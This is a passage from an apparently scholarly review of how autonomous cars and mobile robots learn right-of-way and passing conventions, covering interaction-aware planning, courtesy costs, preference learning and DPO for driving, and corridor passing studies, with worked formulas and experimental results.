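The anchor also kept separate training runs compatible, which the runs in the grid game were not. Cars from five runs did as well with each other as with copies of themselves. But all five runs used the same anchor from Boston, so any unwritten habits the cars shared may have been Boston's. Their success fell when the other cars replayed recordings from Singapore. The researchers suggest that the trained cars had learned to merge and yield in ways that rely on others to respond, which replayed cars can't do. Success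 would also fall if the trained cars had learned the wrong convention for Singapore, and a replay test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Companies usually adapt their cars to a new city by recording people driving there. According to Wang and colleagues, the driving-technology company Wayve has shown that large models can drive without local recordings in cities similar to those in their training data, but still need them in places with distinctly different traffic. In another system, LLaDA, a language model reads the local traffic code and corrects the car's plans. This could supply a written priority rule, but not an unwritten custom.

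None of this work tests moving a driving policy between places that differ mainly in who goes first. California and Germany would be a good pair to test. People drive on the right in both, but at an intersection without signs, the first car to arrive has priority in California and the car on the right has priority in Germany. Wang and colleagues moved policies from Boston and Singapore to Pittsburgh, with similar gains. But their map of Pittsburgh does not show the Pittsburgh left, and one could not tell from a success rate whether the adapted cars had learned to wait for it.

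## Experiments with live drivers and a learned model of their goals

Live drivers may brake, speed up or wave a robot through, whereas recorded drivers can't react to it. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016) that self-driving cars were too defensive because they predicted where other drivers would go and then stayed out of the way. Their car used inverse reinforcement learning to infer what a driver wants, and chose its actions by predicting how the driver would respond to each one. At an intersection, it backed up slightly so that the human would go first, although nobody had programmed that signal.

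### Predicting the response to each action

Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the method in full. The model scores a driver's actions on five features: distance from the edges of the road, position in the lane, speed, heading and closeness to the other car. The driver's reward is a weighted sum of these scores, with no term for stop signs or who arrived first. To set the weights, the researchers recorded one person driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed fixed routes. They assumed that the probability of a sequence of actions is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and looked for the weights that made the recorded driving most likely.

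The robot then solves one optimisation inside another. Let *r* be a plan for the robot's next few moments and *h* the driver's actions over the same period. The robot looks for the plan that maximises

*R*(*r*, *b*(*r*)), where *b*(*r*) is the *h* that maximises *H*(*r*, *h*)

*R* is the robot's reward, *H* is the driver's, and *b*(*r*) is the driver's best response. For each plan it considers, the robot works out what the driver would do and scores the result. It carries out the first step of the best plan and then plans again.

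Real drivers also try to influence the robot. But a game in which both sides do so takes far too long to solve, and Sadigh doubted that people solve such games in everyday driving. Her model therefore treats the driver as a follower who knows what the robot will do in the next few moments and chooses the best response. She acknowledged that this model would work badly with an adversary.

To improve a plan, the robot needs to know how a small change in it would alter the driver's response. At the driver's best response, the slope ∂*H*/∂*h* is zero, because no small change in her own actions would help her. Differentiating that condition gives

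d*b*/d*r* = −(∂²*H*/∂*h*²)⁻¹ · ∂²*H*/∂*h*∂*r*

Suppose the robot is *r* metres behind its stop line and the driver's reward *H* for crossing at *h* metres per second is (4 + *r*)*h* − *h*². The numbers are invented, but the formula makes speed worth more to her when she has more room. Here ∂²*H*/∂*h*² is −2 and ∂²*H*/∂*h*∂*r* is 1, so she crosses 0.5 m/s faster for every metre the robot backs up, which helps if the robot's goal is to get her across first.

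### Backing up at a four-way stop

Anca Dragan, one of the researchers, gave much the same explanation in Nextgov's *These Robots Act Differently When You're Around*. The model had learned from highway driving that people often speed up when they have more space, so at the four-way stop the robot backed up to make space. Dragan said that backing up prompts the person to go because the robot is "clearly not moving forward", which makes a collision even less likely than if it stayed still. The move surprised the researchers. The model had learned nothing about how drivers behave at stop signs, so the move came from a general preference for a clear road.

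Ten people with at least two years' driving experience drove in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a view of the road from above. The robot car was always rewarded for ordinary aims such as driving fast and avoiding collisions, and in the test condition the researchers added a reward for a particular effect on the person. Significantly more people crossed the intersection first when the robot was rewarded for getting them to do so (χ² = 106.41, *p* < 0.0001). On a highway, the robot slowed people down by merging in front of them and got them to change lanes by blocking two lanes at once. People responded in the direction the model predicted, but their responses didn't match its predictions exactly.

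The researchers set the goal of letting the person go first, and the robot worked out only how to achieve it. The study also does not show that reversing was necessary. The comparison robot tended to cross first, so people might have gone just as readily in front of a robot that simply waited.

### Inching forward to test a driver

A model of one driver won't fit every driver. In Waymo's *Why Some Give and Take Could Help Self-Driving Cars Negotiate*, Dragan explained that watching people wasn't enough to reveal their driving styles, because many drivers behave alike when nothing gets in their way. So in another project from 2016, the robot provoked a reaction from drivers to learn their styles.

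The robot assigned probabilities to two types of driver, attentive and distracted. The distracted type was the learned model with less weight on avoiding collisions. After each driver action, the robot multiplied each type's probability by how likely that type was to act that way, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. The robot also earned extra reward for reducing its uncertainty.

Suppose the robot initially gives a driver a 50% chance of being attentive and a 50% chance of being distracted, and that 90% of attentive drivers brake when it inches forward, compared with 20% of distracted ones. If the driver brakes, the probability that she is attentive rises to 82% (0.9 / 1.1). If the robot stays put and both types of driver carry on in the same way, it learns nothing about which type she is.

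Sadigh tested this with eight people, who either concentrated on the road or played a game on a phone. The robot classified them more accurately when it probed than when it only watched. *Planning for Cars that Coordinate with People* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) found that probing also made the robot more efficient. But the robot sometimes came dangerously close to the person's car or even hit it, because its ordinary reward did not balance safety and progress well enough.

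At the intersection, the robot went ahead if the person seemed attentive, and stopped or backed up if they seemed distracted. This is a sensible way to avoid a crash, but it ignores whose turn it is. A driver with priority would lose her turn if she was paying attention and keep it if she was looking at her phone. People who met such robots every day would therefore have a reason to look distracted.

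### Courtesy compared with what?

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, worried that cars of this kind were becoming aggressive, since they cut people off or inched forward to go first. They proposed charging the robot for the inconvenience it causes. The robot minimises

own cost + *λ* · max(0, driver's cost − driver's cost in an alternative situation)

The weight *λ* sets how much courtesy counts. The robot is penalized for leaving the driver worse off than she would be in an alternative situation, but it isn't rewarded for leaving her better off. Sun and colleagues tried three alternatives: the robot isn't there, the robot does all it can to help her, or the robot carries on as it was.

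In most of the simulations, the choice of alternative made no difference. In one of these, a robot without the courtesy term turned left across an oncoming driver and made her brake, while a robot with the term waited in the middle of the intersection until she had passed. But when a person wanted to turn right and a robot was approaching from the left, who went first depended on the alternative chosen.

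Suppose that turning at once costs the person 1, waiting for the robot costs her 4, yielding costs the robot 2, and *λ* is 1. If courtesy is measured against a road without the robot, going first adds a courtesy cost of 3, which is more than the cost of yielding, so the robot yields. If it is measured against the robot carrying on at its current speed, she would have had to wait anyway, so the courtesy cost is zero and the robot goes. Engineers therefore have to decide what each driver is entitled to, as right-of-way rules do, before they can calculate courtesy.

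Courtesy to one driver can also delay another. In a simulation with a high courtesy weight, the robot backed up to block a third car until the person had passed. The robot's objective did not penalize the third car's delay, because the courtesy term covered only the person.

Sun and colleagues also asked whether people drive this way. They used 100 recorded lane changes on Interstate 80 in California to fit two models, one with the courtesy term and one without it. On another 53 lane changes from the same recordings, the model with the term matched the drivers' behavior more closely. This is some evidence of courtesy, but a driver who leaves a generous gap when changing lanes may mainly want to avoid a rear-end collision. The researchers add that even an accurate model of human courtesy may not be what people want from a robot.

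### Copying the surrounding traffic

The courtesy term doesn't help a robot that has never come across a local custom. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, proposed that such a robot should copy whatever nearby drivers consistently do. It measures aspects of their movement, such as speed and direction, in three groups: cars nearby, cars in its own lane, and cars that have passed through its current position. For each aspect and group, it subtracts this penalty from its reward:

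*β* · (distance between its own movement and the group's average) / *σ*²

Here *σ*² is the variance within the group and *β* sets the weight given to conformity. The penalty for departing from the average is 100 times as large when the variance is 0.01 as when it is 1. When drivers all do different things, the variance is high and their average has little effect on what the robot does.

In simulations, the robot swerved with other cars around a stalled vehicle that it could not see. It also moved to the right for an ambulance, though it had no rule about ambulances. But when everyone around it was speeding, it sped up too, and when the three cars ahead of it took a highway exit, it followed them off its route.

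Landolfi and Dragan showed people videos of all four situations, with and without copying. Most people preferred the car that copied, despite the wrong exit. A second study left out the stalled vehicle, which only the copying car had avoided hitting. Still, 83% of participants preferred to ride in the copying car and 91% preferred to share the road with it. Judging by the statistics, each study had only 12 participants. The worst mistake they saw the copying car make was a detour, and they might have been less forgiving if it had followed other cars into a crash.

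Agreement among drivers is also weaker evidence than it looks. Three cars that leave the highway together may have the same destination, or two of them may be following the first. If many robots used this method, they could copy each other's mistakes.

Copying is a particularly poor guide to right-of-way, because when one driver goes, the other has to wait. A robot that copied a car crossing in front of it would hit that car. The third group allows the robot to copy what earlier cars did from its own position instead. But the method measures only how those cars moved, so the robot wouldn't know whether they went because they had arrived first.

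### Why backing up was a tactic

These methods produced behaviour that looked social without anyone hand-coding it. For it to be a convention in Lewis's sense, though, people would have to follow it regularly and expect each other to do so. The robot backed up because it calculated that this was the best move in that one encounter. It predicted the driver's response, but according to the model she went because she had more room, which didn't require her to have any expectations about robots that reverse.

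By contrast, *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* describes a habit that the researchers called piggybacking. They saw it fairly often at stop intersections, and it systematically breaks the rule that cars cross in order of arrival. A practice that many drivers repeat and can come to expect from each other is a much better candidate for a convention than a move that one robot computes afresh each time.

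Backing up would also have trouble spreading. At a busy intersection there is often a car close behind, and reversing towards it could cause a crash or at least alarm its driver. Sadigh's model covered only one human driver, and she called this a bigger limitation than the simple simulator. A driver across the intersection who has never seen a car do this might also think it is rolling back by accident or making room for a truck to turn, and wait to find out.

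Some of the robot's other moves worked by pressure. When the robot cuts in front of another driver, she has to brake or crash. As in the two-car game, once the robot is certain to go, she does best to wait, even if it was her turn. Backing up, by contrast, makes it safer for her to go but leaves her free to wait. Inching forward starts as a way to see how she responds, but becomes pressure once the robot is in her path.

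Repeated encounters can help show whether people give way to a robot out of convention or because it pressures them. People should follow a convention more reliably as they get used to it, because they know what to expect and benefit from conforming. If the robot has only been pressuring them, they may learn to resist.

### When people meet the car again and again

*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) found the second pattern when people repeatedly met a car that used an existing game-theoretic method to make them slow down. Online participants chose whether to yield to the car or pass it, and they passed it more often in the last encounter than in the first. In a driving simulator, the car also slowed people less by the last encounter, as measured by how far they got along their lane. At a roundabout, people rarely yielded to the car, perhaps because they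 thought they had the right of way.

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* that robots lose influence over drivers because their model of the driver is fixed. Such a robot predicts that people will brake every time it merges, but after a few merges they may speed up to keep it out. The researchers' new robot also predicts how its current actions will change the driver's strategy later. They tested it with 20 people in a driving simulator and 11 who interacted with a drone. Over more than 25 encounters, it kept its influence better than earlier methods.

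That models people better, but it isn't evidence of a convention. Sagheb and colleagues define influence as changing a person's strategy in ways that increase the robot's long-term reward. A robot could earn a high reward by repeatedly taking priority from people who resent it. That wouldn't meet Lewis's definition of a convention, which requires people to want the pattern to continue.

Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how people felt about encounters with automated cars. Fifty New York drivers each had 12 encounters in a virtual-reality simulator, at an intersection where both roads had yield signs. One type of car used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers to decide when to cross. A second was meant to always yield, and approached at a slow, steady speed. A third never yielded.

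Participants found the car trained on human encounters less stressful than the other two. They also rated its behaviour more familiar, at 8.27 out of 10, compared with 7.30 for the car that always yielded and 7.41 for the one that never did. The car that always yielded made people hesitate the most. One participant called its slow approach "pushy aggressive", because some drivers inch ahead like that to hurry others through. Another recalled encounters with Waymo cars in San Francisco in which both stopped for up to 30 seconds. If people can mistake yielding for pushing, they could easily misread a robot that inches forward to check whether they are paying attention.

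Refusing to yield did work, at least within an encounter. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026), which analyses the same experiment, reports that the car that never yielded typically crossed first, regardless of who had the right of way. Twenty of the 50 participants described it as aggressive. But a few liked knowing what it would do, and people hesitated no more with it than with the car trained on human encounters, so a robot can be easy to predict even when it takes other people's turns.

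In the interviews, people's idea of priority was also far from the written rule. The automated cars matched the participants' speed so that both would reach the intersection at about the same time. In three of the four layouts, the law gave priority to the car on the right. When Yang and colleagues asked participants how they decide whether to yield, 46 mentioned who arrives first and 36 mentioned which way the other car is turning. Only four mentioned yielding to the car on the right. Most thought priority depends on whether a car is turning, rather than on the side it comes from. A robot that took its turn because it was on the right would surprise many of these drivers. Training on human encounters might prepare it for their expectations, although people may not drive the way they describe in an interview.

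The experiment could not show a convention developing between people and the robot. All the cars looked the same and their behaviours came in random order, so participants could not tell which behaviour to expect. The neural network had also been trained on other drivers beforehand and did not learn from the participants. A better test would have people meet a recognisable robot many times, sometimes with priority and sometimes without. If a convention developed, both sides would hesitate less over time, and people would expect the same behaviour from the next robot of that kind.

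## Learning from people's choices between manoeuvres

In preference learning, people only have to choose between manoeuvres. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) recommends this because people often struggle to demonstrate the behaviour they want or to score it numerically.

### From votes to a price

The standard way to turn such choices into a reward function is the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives the probability that a person prefers manoeuvre A to manoeuvre B as

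*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(*R*(B) − *R*(A)))

*R* is the reward of each manoeuvre. If the rewards are equal, people split evenly between the manoeuvres. If A's reward is higher by 1, 73% choose A, and if it is higher by 3, 95% do. An algorithm looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely.

Suppose the reward function has only two terms. Delay costs 0.2 per second, which means that 73% of raters would pick the quicker of two manoeuvres that differ only by five seconds. Taking another car's priority costs *w*, which the robot has to learn. Raters choose between a robot that waits 4 seconds for a car with priority and one that goes first without waiting. The rewards are −0.8 and −*w*. If 70% of raters prefer the robot that waits, then

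*w* − 0.8 = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

so *w* is about 1.65. A robot that maximises this reward takes priority whenever waiting would cost more than that, which happens at about 8.2 seconds.

Nobody asked the raters about 8-second waits, so the threshold depends on the assumption that each extra second of waiting is equally bad, and on an estimated percentage. With 100 raters, the margin of error around 70% runs from about 61% to 79%, so the threshold could be anywhere between 6 and 11 seconds.

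The rule that a robot must give way has become a penalty for not giving way, which the robot weighs against the time it expects to wait. Time already spent waiting doesn't count, so a robot that expects to be stuck for 10 seconds pushes in at once. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the other car arrived first, the expected penalty halves, and so does the wait it will accept, from about 8 seconds to about 4. Order of arrival works as a convention because both drivers can observe it, but the other driver can't tell whether the robot expects to wait 7 seconds or 9.

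If other vehicles' priority is a hard constraint, or a rulebook ranks it above delay, no amount of delay would justify violating it. The robot could then wait indefinitely at a give-way line if traffic on the main road never let up, whereas one that weighed priority against delay would eventually go, as many people do.

Defenders of learned rewards can reply that a richer reward or a larger penalty can come close to a constraint. If *w* were 1,000, the robot would take priority only to avoid a wait of more than 83 minutes. Engineers could also let the penalty for delay level off at 1.5, so that delay alone could never outweigh a *w* of 1.65. Or they could make the penalty for taking priority depend on how hard the other driver has to brake, which would still let the robot merge into a comfortable gap.

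These are good replies, but people's choices can't easily supply the numbers. If *w* were 20, only about one rater in 200 million would vote against a 4-second wait, so a survey about short waits could not distinguish 20 from 1,000. If every rater votes for waiting, the formula sets no upper limit on *w*, and engineers have to pick one. A penalty large enough to act as a constraint is therefore likely to be a hand-coded rule in another form. The levelled-off penalty for delay also has a weakness, because other terms in the reward function, such as one for harsh braking, could still bring the total above 1.65.

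### Choosing what to ask

Each comparison shows only which of two manoeuvres a person prefers, so it helps to choose the comparisons well. Sadigh and colleagues track how plausible each set of weights is, and ask for the comparison they expect to rule out the most sets.

Suppose the robot knows the penalty for delay and considers any *w* from 0 to 4 equally likely, and the person always answers consistently. A question about a 1-second wait usually teaches the robot little, because anyone with a *w* above 0.2 would rather wait, and that answer eliminates only 5% of the range. A question about a 10-second wait divides the range at 2, so either answer eliminates half. Five questions chosen this way narrow the threshold to a range about 0.6 seconds wide.

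Real answers are less consistent, so the robot lowers its belief in some values instead of ruling them out. In *Learning from Humans for Adaptive Interaction*, Bıyık proposes updating the beliefs the same way as the robot that inched forward to test whether drivers were attentive. If the person prefers the 10-second wait, the robot multiplies its belief in a *w* of 3 by 0.73 and its belief in a *w* of 1 by 0.27, then rescales so that its beliefs sum to 1.

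Sadigh and colleagues' method also designs the manoeuvres itself, within the car's physical limits, instead of choosing from a stock of clips. In driving simulations, it found the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't design new manoeuvres. The researchers then tested it on people, who each answered ten questions and rated the resulting driving on a seven-point scale. According to Sadigh's thesis, people preferred driving based on their learned weights to driving based on altered ones. But the method learned very similar weights for most of them, which she attributed to the simulator and the choice of features. So the study doesn't show that the method can detect differences between people.

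The method can only weigh features that engineers have programmed the robot to measure. If no feature records that the robot took someone's right-of-way, the method can't learn how much this matters to people, however many questions they answer.

The question that would teach the robot most can also be the hardest for the person to answer. *Asking Easy Questions*, by Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, criticises earlier methods because they choose the questions whose answers the robot is most uncertain about, without considering how easy the person will find them. Someone whose *w* is 1.65 would answer almost at random if asked about an 8-second wait. Bıyık reports that letting people say they have no preference makes their answers more reliable and speeds up learning.

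### Skipping the reward function

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers first developed for language models, trains the policy on people's choices without fitting a reward function first. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, survey its use in driving. For each pair of manoeuvres, training minimises

−log *σ*( *β* [ log *π*(A)/*π*₀(A) − log *π*(B)/*π*₀(B) ] )

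A is the manoeuvre people preferred and B the one they rejected. *π* is the probability the policy now gives a manoeuvre, and *π*₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function *σ*(*x*) is 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)), so this is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with *β* log(*π*/*π*₀) in place of the reward.

Suppose a policy waits 40% of the time at a certain junction and otherwise goes, and 70% of raters prefer waiting. Training on these votes raises the probability of waiting to 61% if the engineers set *β* to 1, and to 99.97% if they set it to 0.1.

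The trained policy still trades off delay against priority, waiting at some junctions and going at others, but engineers can find its threshold only by testing it with many different waits. A regulator could cap *w* in an explicit reward function, but DPO provides no such number to cap. However, DPO doesn't require the assumption that every second of delay is equally bad.

DPO also learns only from the pairs it receives, and Yang, Wang and colleagues call the construction of those pairs the central design choice. If no pair contrasts yielding with taking priority, any change in how the car handles priority is a side effect.

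### What the driving studies compared

Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, wanted a planner to drive more aggressively. They used moments when human drivers had taken over from an automated car to work out which situations reveal a driving style, and collected 4,489 clips of aggressive human driving. They then trained the planner by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for staying close to the path the human had driven. Their method, TrajHF, doesn't model pairwise choices.

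The researchers used pairwise choices only to test the result. Five professional annotators looked at 199 clips and judged which path better fitted the aggressive style, without knowing which planner had produced each one. They rated the new planner at least as good as the original in 75% of cases, compared with 65% for a version that had learned from the same clips by imitation. Both figures count ties as successes, and the researchers had picked clips where the original planner was far from the desired style, so the comparison favoured the new planners.

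The annotators judged aggressiveness, not how they would like a car to drive. In one example, the original planner stayed behind some vulnerable road users, while the new one passed them in the opposite lane despite an oncoming vehicle. This manoeuvre raises a question of priority, but the study did not measure whether the new planner made oncoming drivers give way.

*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) created preference pairs without human raters. For each scene, a program sampled 1,024 paths from the policy. The preferred path was the one that best combined closeness to the human driver's path with a high score from a rule-based simulator. The rejected path was the one closest to the human's among those with a very low simulator score. These pairs train the policy to avoid paths that look human but are dangerous. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, DPO raised the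 policy's score from 88.8 to 90.0. Pairing the best path with the worst raised it only to 89.3.

The simulator score is

collisions × road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

where each term runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better. Nothing in it refers to right-of-way. A car that yields and so gets only 0.6 for progress scores 0.83 if everything else is perfect. A car that slips in front of someone with priority, and clears the junction in good time, can score 1. Closeness to the human path counts against this if the recorded driver yielded, but the researchers gave it a tenth of the simulator score's weight. Yang, Wang and colleagues point out that fixed rules often fail to capture such things as whether a car yields at the right moment.

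Human ratings played a larger part in *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with a planner that had learned by imitation and that proposes 12 paths for each scene. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that accepts images and text, camera images from the past few seconds and a map showing each path. They asked it a series of questions about the scene, its hazards and what the other road users would do, and then asked it to pick the best path. Pairing that path with each of the other 11 gave 11 preferences per scene for DPO.

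The researchers compared several ways of training the planner, using a scale based on human ratings from 0 to 10:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Original planner | 7.29 |
| DPO with Gemini's preferences | 7.44 |
| Imitation of the path that people rated highest | 7.84 |
| The same imitation, plus DPO with human preferences | 8.01 |
| The same imitation, plus DPO with Gemini's preferences | 8.16 |

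Most of the improvement came from imitating a path that people had rated highly. Gemini's preferences added another 0.32 points and did better than human preferences. But Gemini supplied 11 pairs per scene and people only three, so this doesn't show that Gemini has better judgement. Scored directly, Gemini's chosen paths averaged 7.30, barely above the 7.23 for the paths the original planner ranked most likely.

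### What the raters saw

The scale comes from *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo dataset of rare and difficult situations. Raters watched 20-second recorded scenes with camera images, a map and the positions of other road users. They could move back and forth in time to see how each five-second path would fit with what the other road users had done. Because those road users did not react to the new path, a rater could see that it led to a near miss with a recorded car, but not whether the car's driver would have braked, waved or sounded the horn.

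Each path started with 10 points. Raters took off 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving, with further deductions at their discretion for combined problems. This scheme sets penalties for different faults on a single scale, much as the two-term reward function does. Illegally taking someone's priority loses 2 points, the same as unnecessary braking and inefficient driving together.

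The scoring is also too coarse to detect a small movement forward. A planner's path gets a rated path's full score if it stays within a zone around that path. For a rated path that begins almost at a standstill, the zone extends 2 metres forwards and backwards after three seconds and 3.6 metres after five. A car that creeps 2 metres over the line can therefore get the same score as one that stays put, although Google's engineers found in 2009 that creeping is crucial at a four-way stop. The scoring also gives every path at least 4, however dangerous it is.

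The dataset includes complicated encounters at stop signs, so researchers could use it to study priority. But Xu, Jerfel and colleagues report only overall averages, and neither TrajHF nor DriveDPO measures right-of-way separately. The gains in these studies therefore don't show whether yielding improved, worsened or stayed the same.

### Whose votes count

The people whose preferences train a robot are usually not the ones who lose their turn to it. The raters in these studies judged paths for the robot's car, and none of the studies asked the driver who would have had to brake. Other sources of preferences have the same bias. Yang, Wang and colleagues describe one method, TakeAD, that learns from moments when an expert takes over from the automated car, and another, Drive My Way, that adapts a car to an individual's driving habits. People inside the car feel any delay themselves, but when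 the car takes priority, much of the burden falls on people outside it.

Engineers' choice of whom to survey can greatly change how long a wait the robot will accept before taking someone else's turn, and therefore how often it does so. Suppose passengers are evenly split between waiting 4 seconds and taking priority, while 95% of drivers who had priority would want the robot to wait. The same formula gives a threshold of 4 seconds from the passengers' votes and about 19 from the other drivers' votes. Combining equal numbers of both gives about 9 seconds, and other mixes can give almost any threshold between 4 and 19.

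Surveying everyone would not settle what to do when they disagree. Suppose half of all raters prefer waiting to nudging forward and nudging forward to going first, while the other half have the opposite order. Every pairwise vote is a tie. If nobody records who gave which answer, the results look the same as if every rater were indifferent, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives all three manoeuvres the same reward. Asking each rater to rank all three would reveal the two camps. Bıyık makes the general point that pairwise comparisons are not enough to learn several distinct sets of preferences, but that rankings can be enough. Even with rankings, someone would still have to choose between the camps or find a compromise.

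Researchers often discard cases that people might disagree about before they measure anything. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test set of 1,166 pairs of paths to check whether automatic scores match human judgement. The main author, who had more than five years of research experience in automated driving, labelled all of them alone and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure agreement between raters. In the 503 pairs where the paths differed only in how much progress the car made, the author preferred the human driver's slower path 60.4% of the time, so even one expert did not consistently favour caution or speed. *DriveJudge* (2026) reused this test set and removed further cases without a clear preference, leaving 862 pairs.

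Replacing people with a model doesn't remove the problem, since the model's preferences also need a source. Models can also be inconsistent. Song and colleagues trained one to choose between paths, and its choices matched the author's labels in 76% of pairs. Swapping the order in which it received the two paths changed its choice in 18% of pairs.

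## Studies of passing and yielding between robots and pedestrians

People walking in corridors, shopping centres and stations have almost nothing like the traffic code that drivers can consult about priority. When two people walk towards each other, they pass smoothly if both move to their own right or both to their own left. As in the two-car game, either outcome works, so a robot has to know which one people expect.

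### A penalty for the wrong side, or a count of where people walk

In 2017, Yu Fan Chen and colleagues at MIT chose a passing rule themselves and trained their robot to follow it. Chu (2017) reported in *New robot rolls with the rules of pedestrian conduct* that they used reinforcement learning in a simulator, rewarding the robot for passing on the right and penalising it for passing on the left. The robot, a knee-high kiosk on wheels, then drove through a busy MIT building for 20 minutes at a time. It moved at 1.2 m/s, chose a new velocity every tenth of a second, generally kept to the right and hit nobody.

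Engineers hand-coded the norm in this system as a term in the reward function. The robot learned by trial and error how to keep right among moving people, including when to move over and how far, but the engineers had already chosen the side. To use the robot where people keep left, they would have to swap the reward and the penalty and retrain it.

In *Socially-Aware Navigation Using Topological Maps and Social Norm Learning*, Johnson and Kuipers (2018) had a robotic wheelchair called Vulcan learn which side to travel on by watching people in buildings at the University of Michigan. It recorded each pedestrian's position on a scale from 0 at the wall on their left to 1 at the wall on their right. The software divided the scale into equal bins and used the share of observations in each bin as the probability *p* of that position. It added a penalty proportional to 1 − *p* to each position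 the wheelchair might take.

Suppose 30 of 100 observations fall in a bin to the right of centre and 5 in a bin to the left. The added penalties are 0.70 for the right bin and 0.95 for the left, each multiplied by a weight the engineers choose, so the wheelchair moves right unless something is in the way. Because the scale is relative to the walls rather than a particular map, the same counts work in a building the wheelchair has never visited.

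The researchers drove Vulcan around a loop of corridors for about 90 minutes with the learned norm and 90 minutes without it. Its average position was 0.48, almost the middle, without the norm and 0.66 with it. It passed oncoming pedestrians on the customary side in 59.5% of 42 encounters without the norm and 88.5% of 61 with it. The average passing distance stayed at about half a metre.

Pedestrians in the corridors also walked 15 to 20 cm further to their right when Vulcan followed the norm. Johnson and Kuipers suggest that Vulcan's behaviour was easier to predict and so strengthened the convention. A simpler explanation is that a wheelchair keeping to its own right leaves more room on the pedestrian's right. The statistical evidence for the shift is probably weaker than it looks, because Vulcan estimated positions 20 times a second and the analysis may have counted each person many times.

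Vulcan's method has two limits that matter for right-of-way. It treats any regularity as a norm, so if people in one building kept left to avoid a row of open doors, the wheelchair would keep left in the next building too. It also counts only positions, so if people wait for others to leave a lift before entering, the counts show where people crossed the threshold but not who waited.

### How people want a cart to behave

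Counting pedestrians also assumes that a robot should move as they do. In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) asked people directly about a self-driving golf cart in a shopping mall or airport. The 116 online participants, from the United States and Canada, judged sketches of nine situations, some imagining themselves as pedestrians near the cart and the others as its passengers.

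Participants clearly preferred to pass another person on the right, but their safety ratings showed no significant preference for either side when the cart met or overtook a single pedestrian. In a corridor full of people walking the same way as the cart, those in the pedestrian role preferred it to move on the left. The most common reason, given 37 times, was the traffic rule that faster vehicles go on the left. But in seven answers, participants cited the rule that vehicles keep right and put the cart on the right, so even people who wanted to follow traffic law disagreed about which side the cart should use.

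Golchoubian and colleagues conclude that people expect a cart to follow traffic rules around groups but have no such preference with one pedestrian. However, participants rated the safety of each option when there was one pedestrian, whereas in the crowded corridor they picked the options they preferred. Someone can rate two options as equally safe and still prefer one, so the number of pedestrians may not explain the whole difference.

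Participants' answers about yielding depended on their role. In one sketch, the cart was stuck behind a pedestrian, with other people on one side and traffic cones on the other. Most participants in the pedestrian role said they would move out of its way, usually to the right. Most of those in the passenger role thought the cart should stay behind until it had room to overtake. The pedestrians mainly said they disliked having the cart behind them, feared being hit or wanted to let a faster vehicle past. Only two answers mentioned that the cart had the right of way. A robot that learned from recordings of people stepping aside could easily learn to act as if it had priority over them, even though some moved just because they were afraid of it.

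When the cart and a pedestrian approached at right angles, participants thought it safer for the cart to stop or slow down than to steer around the person. They rated it safer for the cart to take priority if it signalled first. They thought it less safe for the cart to ask a group to let it through than to follow the group.

The survey shows what people think they would want, but they may react differently to a real cart. A sketch conveys little about speed, size or the sound of something approaching from behind. The participants also had time to think about decisions that pedestrians normally make in a second or two.

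### Signalling a side in a narrow hallway

In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) observed those quick decisions in a mock hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. Forty-five people from a university walked back and forth, putting stickers on an easel at each end, while a wheeled robot travelled the other way. Each person met the robot under each of five control programs.

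The study concerned legibility, which is how quickly and confidently an observer can tell what a robot intends. Three of the programs used this formula for the probability that a pedestrian attributes intention *g* to the robot:

*P*(*g*) = exp(−*C*(*g*)/*λ*) / Σ exp(−*C*(*g*′)/*λ*)

*C*(*g*) is higher the worse the robot's movement fits the intention *g*, and the sum covers all the intentions considered. *λ* represents inattention. Suppose the only intentions are passing on the left and passing on the right, and *C* is lower by 1 for the right. An attentive pedestrian with a *λ* of 1 gives the right a probability of 73%, while a distracted one with a *λ* of 4 gives it only 56%. The robot received a reward for raising the probability of its true intention. The first step of its three-second plan counted ten times as much as the last, which favored moving over early.

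The programs differed in what they tried to signal:

| What the robot did | Time between settling the conflict and closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence rating, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided collisions without signalling | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Signalled its destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |
| Signalled a side chosen at random | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| Signalled the side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
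| Reinforced the side on which they already seemed to be passing | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |

In 69% of encounters, the person and the robot passed on the same side, so a convention clearly influenced how they passed. The share was highest for the two programs that settled conflicts latest, at 81% when the robot signalled its destination and 76% when it didn't signal. With those programs, the person had to choose a side and usually chose the customary one at the last moment. The robot that picked a side at random went against the custom about half the time, but it settled conflicts about a second earlier.

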